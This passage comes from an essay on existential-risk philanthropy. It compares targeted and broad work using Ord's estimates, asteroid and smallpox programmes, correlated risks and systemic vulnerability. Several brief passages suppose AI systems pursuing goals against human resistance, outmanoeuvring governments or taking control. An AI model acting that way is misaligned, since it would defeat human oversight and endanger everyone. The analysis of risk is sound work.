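Covid is probably the best recent test. Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, that experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but companies had several quite different ones ready within one. That speed will help against other pathogens. A political lesson applies more widely. Ord had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger, such as a visibly approaching asteroid, would unite humanity. Covid did so to some extent, but within months people divided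 along the usual national and party lines, so whoever responds to the next emergency should use those early months well. He also thought that the World Health Organization and the main US public health agency performed worse than their reputations, and mentions the hypothesis that their skills had declined over decades without a crisis. If so, practice on one threat keeps an institution ready for another.

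But people did not act on all these lessons. Specialists in biological threats expected a burst of spending after the pandemic and planned to direct it towards a wide range of possible pandemics before interest faded. The burst never came. Ord calls Britain's spending on future pandemics disappointingly weak and America's even worse.

The third reason, that solving one risk might lower others, is the weakest. McDougall's example was AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thought success there would help massively against natural risks, but admitted that this was speculative. Even if he is right, the gain is small, because natural risks are a tiny part of the total by Ord's estimates. Aligned AI would have to help against engineered pandemics or nuclear war to make much difference.

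The evidence on pandemics is mixed. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million. Faster progress in biology brings better medicines, but it may also create new dangers sooner, with less time to prepare. Language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) can make it easier for people with little training to learn how to engineer a pathogen. A model that does what its user wants doesn't protect anyone if the user is a terrorist. The commenter made much the same point when he asked how well-meaning researchers expected to manage hostile governments, terrorists and drug gangs.

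Side benefits are easier to find within a single risk. Ord was surprised by how rarely people caught Covid on planes, and credits this largely to the planes' air conditioning and filters. Offices and schools could install similar systems, or lamps that kill germs with a band of ultraviolet light that may be safe for skin and eyes. These measures work against new and engineered pathogens as well as familiar ones, and would also reduce colds and flu. They require little of the public, and research on them does not help attackers. These are all reasons for a donor worried about pandemics to favour them, but the measures do not lower the risk from AI or nuclear weapons.

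### Looking ahead from 1500 and 1800

More generally, supporters of broad work have reason to distrust anyone who picks out a particular threat, because people have been so bad at predicting what would matter. The EA Forum entry collects three thought experiments on the subject.

In an example of Beckstead's, someone in the year 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone, and decides that people in the future should have fast long-distance communication and use it as well as possible. He has almost no idea how a telephone might work, so drawing designs for one would be pointless. He would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, so that later generations can work out the details.

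In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as he can but knows nothing of game theory, computation or most of modern biology and economics. If he bet on the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly get it wrong. But he might have guessed that peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and institutions that benefit all sides would still be important. Tomasik recommends similar work today because it seems likely to do good in many different scenarios.

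The third comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who imagines an Englishman in 1500. The man reasons that preventing humanity's destruction is the most important task, so he devotes his life to studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. Gwern says this research is worthless unless it happens to produce good arguments for atheism. If the man had worked and invested, or made a scientific discovery, he could have contributed a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and rockets.

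All three assume that people far from a threat know too little to work on it, and so tend to pick the wrong threat. Beckstead's reader differs slightly because he has the right goal and lacks only the means, but anything specific he did would also be wasted. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made a similar point in 1973, when he asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb.

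This is surely correct as a description of 1500. We can be less certain that broad work would have been better, because we choose the broad work in these thought experiments with hindsight. We know that science and trade were about to transform the world, but a devout Englishman at the time who wanted to build up humanity's general capacities might well have paid for a monastery.

It is also odd to present economic growth as a way to reduce existential risk. In 1500 humanity faced little besides natural risks, and on Ord's figures, five centuries of discovery and growth have made the danger more than a thousand times greater. Discovery and growth also greatly improved people's lives and may yet provide the means to remove the danger, but Gwern's investor would have helped pay for hydrogen bombs as well as vaccines. Tomasik's peace and wisdom would have been better goals, if the altruist of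 1800 could have found a project that reliably promoted either.

Ord answers the thought experiments by arguing that earlier centuries are a misleading comparison, because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed only since about the mid-twentieth century. Nobody in 1500 could have done anything specific about nuclear weapons, but today's physicists and diplomats can inspect, count and negotiate over them.

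Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* support working on particular threats. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from unforeseen man-made threats. AI and engineered pandemics make up about 70% of the sum of all his figures, and the unforeseen threats about 17%. If he is roughly right, most of the risk comes from threats that donors can already identify.

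This reasoning is somewhat circular, though. Gwern's Englishman could have drawn up a similar table with the Apocalypse at the top. Ord has far better grounds for his entries, because armies have used nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories, and he is looking decades ahead rather than centuries. But he had less evidence for AI, his largest entry, and his view of it changed soon after the book came out. While he was writing, the leading systems were programs that had learned by trial and error to beat any opponent at games, and he focused on the danger of such a system pursuing its goals against human resistance. By early 2024, Ord thought this scenario no longer applied directly, because the leading systems had become language models, which need not pursue goals at all and are trained on an immense amount of text about human values. He expected that people would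 be able to turn language models into powerful agents (systems that act on their own to achieve a goal). Developers have since done so, which makes the older worry relevant again.

So Ord had picked a threat that still worries him, but its form changed twice in about six years. That is a much milder error than studying the Devil, though it could still ruin a project suited to only one form of the threat.

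### Acting early

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most important risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see how likely it is and what would help.

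He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. A few ordinary doubts are enough to produce a discount of about that size. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is the right one, a 50% chance that the method is right, and a 40% chance that nobody else would have done the work, only 10% of the value remains.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens, because people spend longer going the right way. Training is useful for the rest of a career. Money invested at a few per cent a year doubles in two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought early work of these kinds could be ten times as valuable as the same work done later. Some research also has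 to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect, and did not know how many years of warning it would justify.

*The Precipice* also argues that early action has more leverage but is easier to waste. Early effort should therefore go mainly into knowledge and general capacity, and later effort into specific solutions. Ord allowed exceptions in 2014. Some early research is necessary to find out whether a risk is real, or to persuade other academics to take it seriously, and a movement that never does anything concrete will struggle to raise money. In each case, though, the early research is useful mainly because it leads to a better or larger effort.

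This part of the argument favours broad work more than one might expect from Ord. Money, political influence and trained people can all move to a different threat if the first choice turns out to be wrong. Greaves and Tarsney go further and defend patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or even centuries so that future altruists have more to spend. A government might seize the fund, its managers might lose interest in doing good, and the future may need the money less. Greaves and Tarsney still think a little more saving of this kind would be an improvement, since so few people do it. With existential risk, there is also the danger that the catastrophe happens before the money is spent.

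How much weight to give this depends on when advanced AI is likely to arrive. In 2014, Ord was relying on a survey of experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, enough time to build first and specialise later. More than a decade has since passed. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that nobody should feel sure, because there isn't enough evidence to settle it. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could easily be more than a decade away. Because the range of possible dates is so wide, a donor has reason to pay for some work that would help within a few years and some that would take twenty, rather than concentrating entirely on either.

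### The record of targeted work

The search for asteroids is the clearest success. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal a little late, and astronomers have now found about 95% of them. Thorstad reports that this cost $70 million.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in roughly one century out of 6,000. Astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the 5% they haven't found, so his estimate for the coming century falls to 1 in 120,000.

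The money spent on the survey bought a chance of being warned about an impact. Before it began, the survey had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of finding an asteroid due to hit Earth this century. If such an impact would kill a billion people and a warning would give humanity an even chance of preventing it, the survey saved about 80,000 lives in expectation, at less than $900 each. This excludes the cost of a deflection mission, which would almost certainly never be needed. The best health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life, so the survey was excellent value even for someone who cares nothing about the far future.

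A warning is useful only if someone can deflect the asteroid. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one and threatened nobody. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in its orbit of nearly twelve hours as a success, and the collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes. A kilometre-wide asteroid would be much harder to deflect because it has more than 200 times the volume of Dimorphos, but the method works. The programme also fits Ord's advice about timing, since astronomers searched for dangerous asteroids for decades before anyone built a spacecraft to deflect one.

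Asteroids are unusually easy to study. They follow predictable paths, they do not hide or adapt to what people do, and astronomers can estimate how many remain. They also pose one of the smallest existential risks on Ord's list, about one in a million over the next century. The survey is strong evidence that a small, well-defined project can achieve a great deal, but only weak evidence that such a project could achieve as much against the risks from AI or engineered pathogens.

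Smallpox was a harder problem, because people had to cooperate in almost every country. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign, the disease was still killing about two million people a year. Health workers vaccinated widely, traced each outbreak, and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, or $150 for each death prevented in a single year, and it has saved lives every year since.

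*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' career guide, compares fighting disease with a popular form of broad work, promoting world peace. Annual deaths from infectious diseases fell sharply between 1960 and 2001, while deaths in war stayed around a steady average, and the guide concludes that fighting disease saved more lives than world peace would have. The comparison is fair for deaths that occurred, but it leaves out the nuclear war that could have happened, which is the main reason someone concerned with existential risk would work for peace.

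Smallpox also shows the limits of McDougall's other two reasons. In 1988 the World Health Organization and its partners set out to eradicate polio by 2000, but more than 35 years later they still had not done so. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an unmistakable rash, so health workers could find each outbreak. Most people with polio have no symptoms, so the most effective part of the smallpox strategy doesn't carry over well. Since countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox once it was gone, few younger people are immune to it. If someone released the virus from a laboratory or recreated it, it could spread more easily than before.

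Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample. Governments, scientists and campaigners have worked on them for some eighty years without eliminating the threat. Their work has helped cut the world's stockpiles from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, although much of the reduction was due to the end of the Cold War. The remaining warheads could still destroy a great many cities, and governments can build more.

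Ord thought in early 2024 that nuclear risk had gone up. The Russian invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone had expected when he wrote his book. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had two years left, and he expected stockpiles to start growing again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of private and charitable funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn, and experts were leaving the field.

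The nuclear case shows that some threats need constant attention, and that people can lose in a few years what they gained over decades. Unlike the eradication of smallpox, which lasts unless someone brings the disease back, an arms treaty works only while governments keep it. The Forum commenter took the nuclear case as proof that working on particular risks fails in the end, but the right comparison is with how large the threat would be if nobody had done anything. Ord says that if arsenals are going to grow, campaigners may make the difference between a dramatic rise and a mild one. A mild rise would look like failure on a graph, but preventing a dramatic one might be worth more than anything else they could have done with the money.

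### How long the good opportunities last

NASA found the largest asteroids first because they are the brightest. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but by the deadline it had found fewer than half. To finish the search, it is building a space telescope for about $1.2 billion, some seventeen times the cost of the first survey. The telescope will look for objects that could devastate a region but not end civilisation. Targeted work on other risks may follow the same pattern, with a few cheap and excellent projects at the start and much less impressive ones afterwards.

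Greaves and Tarsney ask how much the world could spend on reducing existential risk as a whole before the best remaining projects were no better than helping people alive today. The usual case for such work is about the value of an extra dollar, given how little the world spends now. That case could be correct and still call for only a modest shift of resources, perhaps less than 2% of world output.

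To see what this depends on, they assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending achieves as much as the last. There is some support for this in studies of research, though they call the case far from conclusive. They also assume that the world spends 0.001% of its output on existential risk, that it spends everything else on consumption, and that the next dollar against existential risk does m times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year. Their assumptions imply a simple formula for the best share of world output to spend on existential risk:

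best share = m / (m + 4,000)

The best share is about 0.25%, or $250 billion a year, if m is 10, and 71% if m is 10,000. Greaves and Tarsney report that some people who take the far future seriously put m at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. They think there are reasonable grounds for this whole range, because estimates of how many people might live in the future differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

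Even the lower figure is 250 times what the model assumes the world spends today. It is this high partly because the best allocation also shares consumption equally. Everyone then gets about $12,500 a year, so an extra dollar is worth much less to them than to someone living on $500. If incomes stayed as unequal as they are now, an extra dollar spent on existential risk would do more good than a dollar given to the poorest until such spending reached $10 billion a year. So if returns are logarithmic, good targeted projects would not run out soon, even on the modest view of their value.

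Returns can diminish much faster in a single field. Under the same rule, if the donor gives her $10 million to a field that already has $20 million, she gets about 81% of what she would expect if every dollar did as much good as her first. When a funder that provides 45% of a field's budget withdraws, as MacArthur did, the rule implies that the value of the next dollar rises by about 80%. The actual rise is probably smaller, since the experts who could have used the money may have found other jobs.

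Greaves and Tarsney describe two worlds that might result if people kept moving resources towards existential safety. In one, returns to targeted work stay high, so most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety laboratories or counterterrorism, and live on rice and beans with little healthcare and no entertainment. In the other, returns to targeted work fall quickly. Once the best specific projects are funded, the most effective remaining ways to lower existential risk are good government, a healthy economy, and a free and well-educated population. Greaves and Tarsney find the first world somewhat less plausible, mainly because people would rebel against it. In the second, broad work gradually replaces targeted work, so a donor could agree with McDougall today and her grandchildren could reasonably agree with the commenter.

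## Risks that share causes or trigger one another

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk gives the correct overall chance of survival only if the risks are independent, and many are not. Hostility between two great powers, for example, makes nuclear war more likely and gives each a reason to rush out AI systems before the other. A donor who ignores such connections may pay for a project that achieves nothing, or overlook one that would lower several risks at once.

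### Four kinds of connection

A common cause is a condition that makes several disasters more likely. The usual example is hostility between great powers. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) explains that tension makes governments less willing to cooperate against other dangers and can drive competition that makes those dangers worse. Climate change might in turn contribute to this hostility. In an example from the EA Forum's *Compound existential risk*, it raises international tensions, which set off an AI race.

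One disaster can also trigger another. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. The particles soon fall out, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a solar flare or a nuclear war stopped the flights for a long time, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive very quickly, with effects that Cremer and Kemp expect to be catastrophic. The outcome is less clear after a nuclear war, because smoke from burning cities would also block sunlight and might offset some of the warming for a few years.

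A shared vulnerability is a weakness that lets many hazards do great harm. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, mention one, the world's dependence on a few staple crops. Because of it, a natural blight, an engineered crop disease or a bad year in the main exporting regions could each cause a famine.

A remedy for one risk can raise another. Liu, Lauta and Maas consider surveillance by advanced AI, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian government could use the same system to find its opponents. The surveillance might also reveal where a rival hides its nuclear missiles, and a country that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first.

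### Removing one of two connected risks

The effect of these connections is easiest to see in a hypothetical case with two risks, where A has a 10% chance of ending civilisation over some period and B has a 5% chance.

| How A and B are related | Total risk | Gain from removing A | Gain from removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes only in futures where A does too | 10% | 5 points | none |
| Independent | 14.5% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
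| Never both in the same future | 15% | 10 points | 5 points |

Removing a risk helps only in futures where it would have occurred alone. In the top row, a donor who spent her whole budget eliminating B would therefore gain nothing, even though B has a 5% chance of happening.

To fill in the table, though, a donor has to know what causes what, as well as how often the two disasters occur together. The top row assumes that A and B merely coincide, perhaps because the same incompetent government would fail to stop either, so preventing A would leave B's 5% in place. But if A triggers B, preventing A prevents both, and the gain is the full 10 points.

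When risks merely coincide, their overlap reduces the benefit of removing either one by the same number of percentage points, which is a larger fraction of the smaller risk. If A has a 10% chance of striking, B has a 5% chance, and both would strike in 3% of futures, removing A gains 7 points and removing B gains 2. A is then three and a half times as valuable to remove, although it is only twice as likely. This is why Ord concludes that positive correlation favours work on the larger risks.

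When risks are independent and all very small, overlap hardly matters and the gains from reducing each one nearly add up, as Elga, Zhu and Griffiths accept. But overlap can matter a lot when small risks depend on each other. If two risks of 0.1% always occur together, the total risk is 0.1%, and removing only one of them doesn't reduce it.

Risks that exclude each other are harder to find, but *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) gives an example. The great filter is a hypothetical obstacle that stops almost all life from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space, which would explain why astronomers have never seen such a civilisation. If the obstacle is still ahead, humanity will probably not get past it. An AI that destroyed its makers seems a poor candidate for the filter, because it could presumably spread through space. Miller treats the filter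 and destructive AI as anti-correlated dangers and models cases where at most one of them is real.

Evidence for both dangers can then be less worrying than evidence for one. Someone might think it equally likely that the filter is the danger, that AI is, or that neither is. She then gets a warning about AI. Compared with the case where neither is the danger, this warning is three times as likely if AI is and a third as likely if the filter is. It raises her confidence that humanity faces one of the two dangers from 67% to 77%. An equally strong warning about the filter would cancel the first and return her confidence to 67%.

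### Catastrophes that need two events

Some catastrophes might happen only if two things go wrong together. The EA Forum entry calls these compound risks and notes that neither event has to be an existential risk by itself. For example, civilisation might be able to recover from a great war or an engineered pathogen but not from both, because the war would wreck the hospitals and laboratories needed to contain the outbreak. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1%.

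Preventing either the war or the pathogen removes that entire 1%. Each therefore contributes one percentage point, and their contributions add up to twice the total.

The share of the risk due to war therefore depends on the order in which people deal with the two threats. It is 100% if they deal with war first, and zero if they have already dealt with the pathogen. Averaging over the two orders gives 50% for each threat, which may be a fair way to divide the risk between them, but eliminating either one would remove all of the risk or none of it.

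Connected risks are a problem for any list that gives each threat its own share of the total. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that people can compare specific risks by their contribution to the overall risk, assuming the risks differ in probability but not in severity. That assumption is usually reasonable for existential risks, since nearly everything is lost in each case. But the contributions also have to be separate, and those of connected risks are not. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes on Ord's book, includes the question of how to account for correlations between risks when estimating their importance.

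The donor needs to know how far the total would fall if she funded a project, given what everyone else is doing. She doesn't need to know the shares. In the example, halving the chance of war cuts the total from 1% to 0.5%, but it makes no difference to the total if another funder is about to eliminate the pathogen.

Compound risks also reverse the Forum commenter's objection. When any one of several threats would be fatal, each solution is worth more once the others are in place. But when a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, preventing either one is enough, so also preventing the other adds nothing.

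### Putting a value on a risk factor

Ord's idea of a risk factor gives the donor a way to price some of these connections. For war, the calculation is:

reduction in existential risk = fall in the chance of war × (existential risk if war happens − existential risk if it does not)

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord estimates that great-power war effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. That is at least a hundred times his figure for all natural risks combined. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years. At that rate, the chance over a century would be about 74%.

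If we take Ord's figure as exactly one percentage point, a century with such a war would have about 1.35 points more existential risk than a century without one. A project that lowered the chance of war by a tenth of a point would then lower existential risk by about 1 in 74,000. A project on AI would have to remove one part in 7,400 of the 10% risk that Ord assigns to AI to do as much good. The donor can compare a peace institute with an AI laboratory in the same units, but she still has to judge which of these reductions her $10 million could buy.

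Adding the percentage point for war to Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics would count some of the risk twice. If a war led governments to deploy a dangerous AI system, the same catastrophe would count towards the figures for both war and AI.

The difference in brackets also has to measure only the effect of the war itself. Countries that fight each other are usually bitter rivals beforehand, and their rivalry might produce a reckless AI race even without a war. A treaty that prevented the war but left the rivalry intact would lower existential risk by less than a simple comparison of warlike and peaceful periods suggests.

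Liu and colleagues count competition as a source of vulnerability because it can trap everyone in an outcome that nobody wants. A firm that tests its products for an extra year may lose its market, and a government that renounces a weapon may face a rival that has not. If the same competition drives AI races, arms races and the neglect of safety rules, weakening it would reduce all of those risks.

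But a common cause may be the hardest thing to change. To reduce rivalry between countries, most governments would have to change their behaviour at about the same time, and diplomats have been trying to persuade them for centuries. Slower progress can be offset to some extent if the common cause accounts for more risk. Suppose rivalry accounts for five percentage points of risk and a particular threat for one. Money spent on rivalry then does more good if the percentage by which it reduces that risk is more than a fifth of what the same money would achieve against the threat. A donor with $10 million may not be able to achieve even that.

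The chance of war is hard to judge. About two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it seemed "almost unthinkable" that any great powers would fight each other in the 2020s.

*A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a programme for writing critiques, praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks and his use of risk factors, but finds no clear way to weigh his various tests of importance against one another. It gives the example of two people who disagree about which risk to put first. One chooses AI because it has the highest probability and might give no warning. The other chooses nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave humanity weaker against everything else. Both could convert their reasons into points of total existential risk, as in the calculation for war. They would then be arguing about the same quantity, but they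 would probably still disagree about how much weaker a war would leave humanity, because nobody has observed the aftermath of a nuclear war between great powers.

### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues would go further and stop treating particular hazards as the centre of the problem. In steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. A hazard harms people only if they are vulnerable to it and exposed to it.
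2. A vulnerable society can collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would survive.
3. Many hazards do their harm through the same vulnerabilities.
4. Blocking one hazard therefore leaves many routes to collapse open.
5. So people should work on vulnerability and exposure as well as on hazards.

They summarise the first step as an equation:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

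In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is the weakness of the buildings, and people are exposed if their city lies in an earthquake zone. An equally strong earthquake in an empty desert would kill nobody because nobody would be exposed.

Taken literally, the equation is a strong argument for broad work. If ten equally large hazards all act through one vulnerability, halving a single hazard lowers the total risk by 5%, while halving the vulnerability lowers it by 50%. The vulnerability would be the better target even if halving it took nine times as much effort as halving one hazard.

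The advantage shrinks if one hazard is much larger than the rest and does not depend on the vulnerability. Liu and colleagues admit that some hazards are so extreme that people can only address them directly. Social resilience would not help against their example, a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable.

The important question for the donor is whether AI belongs in the same category. More varied crops and stronger electricity grids would do little against an AI system that had already outmanoeuvred every government. Better institutions might still stop people from building such a system, so some vulnerabilities matter before it exists, even if none matter afterwards.

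Reducing vulnerability could be worth a lot even on the pessimistic assumption that it does nothing about AI. Ord's estimates for all the other risks add up to about nine percentage points. Cutting those risks by a fifth would remove about 1.8 points, as much as cutting the risk from AI by 18%. But it might involve rebuilding power grids, farms and health systems on every continent, whereas a few hundred more researchers might make a noticeable difference to AI safety.

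The second step of the argument relies partly on history. Past civilisations often declined slowly through several interacting problems, and a small external shock could destroy one that was already weak. Liu and colleagues call such slow declines boring apocalypses, and suspect that they could undo any success against more spectacular threats. The historical cases are good evidence that vulnerability matters for collapse, but much weaker evidence about existential risk, because those collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. A collapse today might spread further because countries depend on each other for food, fuel and medicine, but it would also have to be permanent to be an existential catastrophe.

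It helps to ask why a vulnerability exists. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food, water and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a warning system for supervolcanoes. Many are by-products of useful activity. For example, engineers centralised electricity grids for efficiency, and a solar flare could now knock out a whole country's supply.

Governments also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. The US keeps missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, even though the warning systems can fail. The theorist Kenneth Boulding observed that if nuclear weapons had no chance of going off, "they would not deter anybody". A donor who funds a volcano warning system mainly has to overcome indifference, but one who campaigns against launch on warning has to persuade a government to give up something it values.

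Liu and colleagues also worry that simple technical fixes make politicians complacent. A government that pays for vaccine factories may put off harder reforms because it feels it has dealt with pandemics. This could certainly happen, but it is a reason to follow the factories with other measures rather than not build them.

### Better collective decisions

Identifying a systemic cause of risk helps a donor only if someone can propose a way to address it and estimate the effect. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) at least propose specific interventions. They argue that weak collective decision-making makes humanity vulnerable to many risks at once. They compare humanity to a tightrope walker who might fall because of a gust of wind or a shake of the body, and argue that giving her a balancing pole is more useful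 than trying to prevent every gust.

In experiments, small groups brainstormed, negotiated, and solved verbal, mathematical and moral problems. Groups that did well on some tasks tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. The members' intelligence mattered less than how they worked together. Groups did better when people read social cues well and took roughly equal turns to speak. Talking can help people find better answers, but it can also make them copy each other and lose the benefit of independent opinions.

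Forecasting is the easiest part of this to measure. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices show how likely they collectively think each event is. One experimental market predicted rates of epidemic disease better than extrapolation from past trends did. In forecasting tournaments, organisers identify the best forecasters, put them in teams and combine their estimates. Over short and medium periods, these combined estimates have consistently been more accurate than those of individual experts. A donor could pay for more of this work and check whether the forecasts improved.

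It would be hard to check whether existential risk had fallen. A forecast could help only if officials saw it, believed it and acted on it in time. The groups in the experiments were small and usually shared a goal, unlike the governments of hostile countries. Being good at working together can also be dangerous, since a well-run weapons laboratory is presumably better at building weapons.

In their own history, Yang and Sandberg note that small groups of committed people have often been the first to identify a danger. Clair Patterson built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and a group of atmospheric scientists discovered that the ozone layer was thinning. Yang and Sandberg say the asteroid and AI safety communities play this role today. Better collective decisions would help a government respond to warnings, but somebody still has to know enough about a particular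 threat to warn of it.

### Judging hazards one at a time

Cremer and Kemp object to asking of each hazard whether it could kill everyone. They argue that this rewards speculation. Researchers know enough about climate change to rule out many of the ways it might cause extinction, but they know much less about future AI systems and can rule out less, so AI ends up near the top of the list of extinction risks.

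This is a fair warning about one way to make mistakes, but it doesn't show that AI is lower on the list than people think. People who don't understand a new technology can underestimate its dangers as well as overestimate them.

Cremer and Kemp also reject the distinction between direct risks and risk factors. To draw it, researchers would have to know which disasters could destroy humanity and which would only weaken it. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, so such precise knowledge of the whole world seems far out of reach. A volcanic eruption too small to appear on Ord's list might be catastrophic if it cut off a few vital shipping lanes or cables.

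They would replace the question "Is this an existential risk?" with "Given the present state of the world, how much does a particular process or event raise the overall chance of extinction, and by what plausible routes?" This is a better question, and nearly the one the calculation for war is meant to answer, but it is no easier. Anyone who doubts Ord's 10% estimate for AI should be at least as doubtful about an estimate of how drought, migration, food prices and diplomacy would together change the chance of extinction.

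More detailed models would cover more routes to catastrophe, but they would also need more numbers, many of which researchers would have to guess. A simple model that treats threats separately is good enough if the connections it leaves out are too weak to change which project ranks first. That may well be the case when one threat is much larger than the others and would be fatal almost regardless of the state of the world. It is less likely for climate change or volcanic eruptions, which would do most of their harm through their effects on food, trade and politics.

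Cremer and Kemp also warn that remedies can do harm, which they call response risk. The US passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, greatly expanding the government's powers. Fear of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and to build an enormous system of secrecy. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after adjusting for severity. Governments may use more of these powers when things are already going badly, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths. But it doesn't support the idea that an emergency requires a government to suspend the normal rules either.

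A donor can include the risks a response would create in her calculation. If a surveillance system would lower the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.3 points but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by 0.2, the net gain is 0.1, and a small error in either estimate could turn it into a loss.

### Gradual damage from AI

The same dispute arises over AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) taking control in pursuit of a harmful goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a long series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

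The smaller harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, biased automated decisions, malicious use, and damage to political and economic stability. Researchers usually classify these as ethical or social risks and study them separately from existential ones. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a mistake because, on the accumulative hypothesis, the social risks are an early stage of the existential risk. A donor who accepts this hypothesis could fund work on misinformation, for example, to reduce existential risk, even if she might otherwise have dismissed that work as too minor.

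She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission is tiny but the total changes the climate. Carbon dioxide accumulates because nature removes it slowly. Societies can repair themselves much faster by passing laws, changing habits and replacing failing institutions, so whether the harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a society's resilience starts at 100, AI removes 2 points a year, and the society is in danger below 50. Without repair, resilience falls to 50 in 25 years. If people restore a tenth of the lost resilience each year, the decline slows and resilience never falls below 80. If AI does three times as much damage and the repair rate stays the same, resilience falls towards 40, which puts the society in danger. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs evidence that harm is outpacing repair, which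 a list of harms cannot provide.

The final shock must also cause a permanent collapse, not just a few bad decades. As Kasirzadeh says, the two hypotheses are compatible. They are also connected, because a society that can no longer agree on basic facts will find it harder to regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. This may be the most plausible way for social harms to raise existential risk, and it doesn't require society to collapse first.

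### Slowing dangerous technology

If new knowledge keeps creating new threats, the most direct systemic proposal is the one the Forum commenter favoured, to slow the growth of knowledge, or at least of its most dangerous parts. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point in more detail, asking why researchers so rarely discuss how to stop emerging technologies when most existential risk comes from them.

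Some researchers believe that people can't prevent dangerous technologies from being developed. Bostrom conjectured that if technological development does not stop altogether, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Others argue that military and economic competition makes countries build anything that offers a large strategic advantage. Researchers who hold such views usually recommend differential technological development instead, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. For example, AI alignment would be solved before anyone builds the most powerful systems.

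Cremer and Kemp doubt that adjusting the speed of different fields of research is any easier than a ban. A moratorium on one kind of research needs only one rule, but adjusting speeds would require somebody to predict, years or decades ahead, which future technologies will be dangerous, and then to speed up or slow down many connected fields around the world.

Cremer and Kemp's main historical example is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the US tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply lines. In 1976 countries agreed on a convention against the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. This example shows that governments can give up a military technology. But they gave up little, because weather is an unreliable weapon, and the convention prohibits hostile use rather than the knowledge itself. A technology with large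 commercial profits and obvious military value would be much harder to stop.

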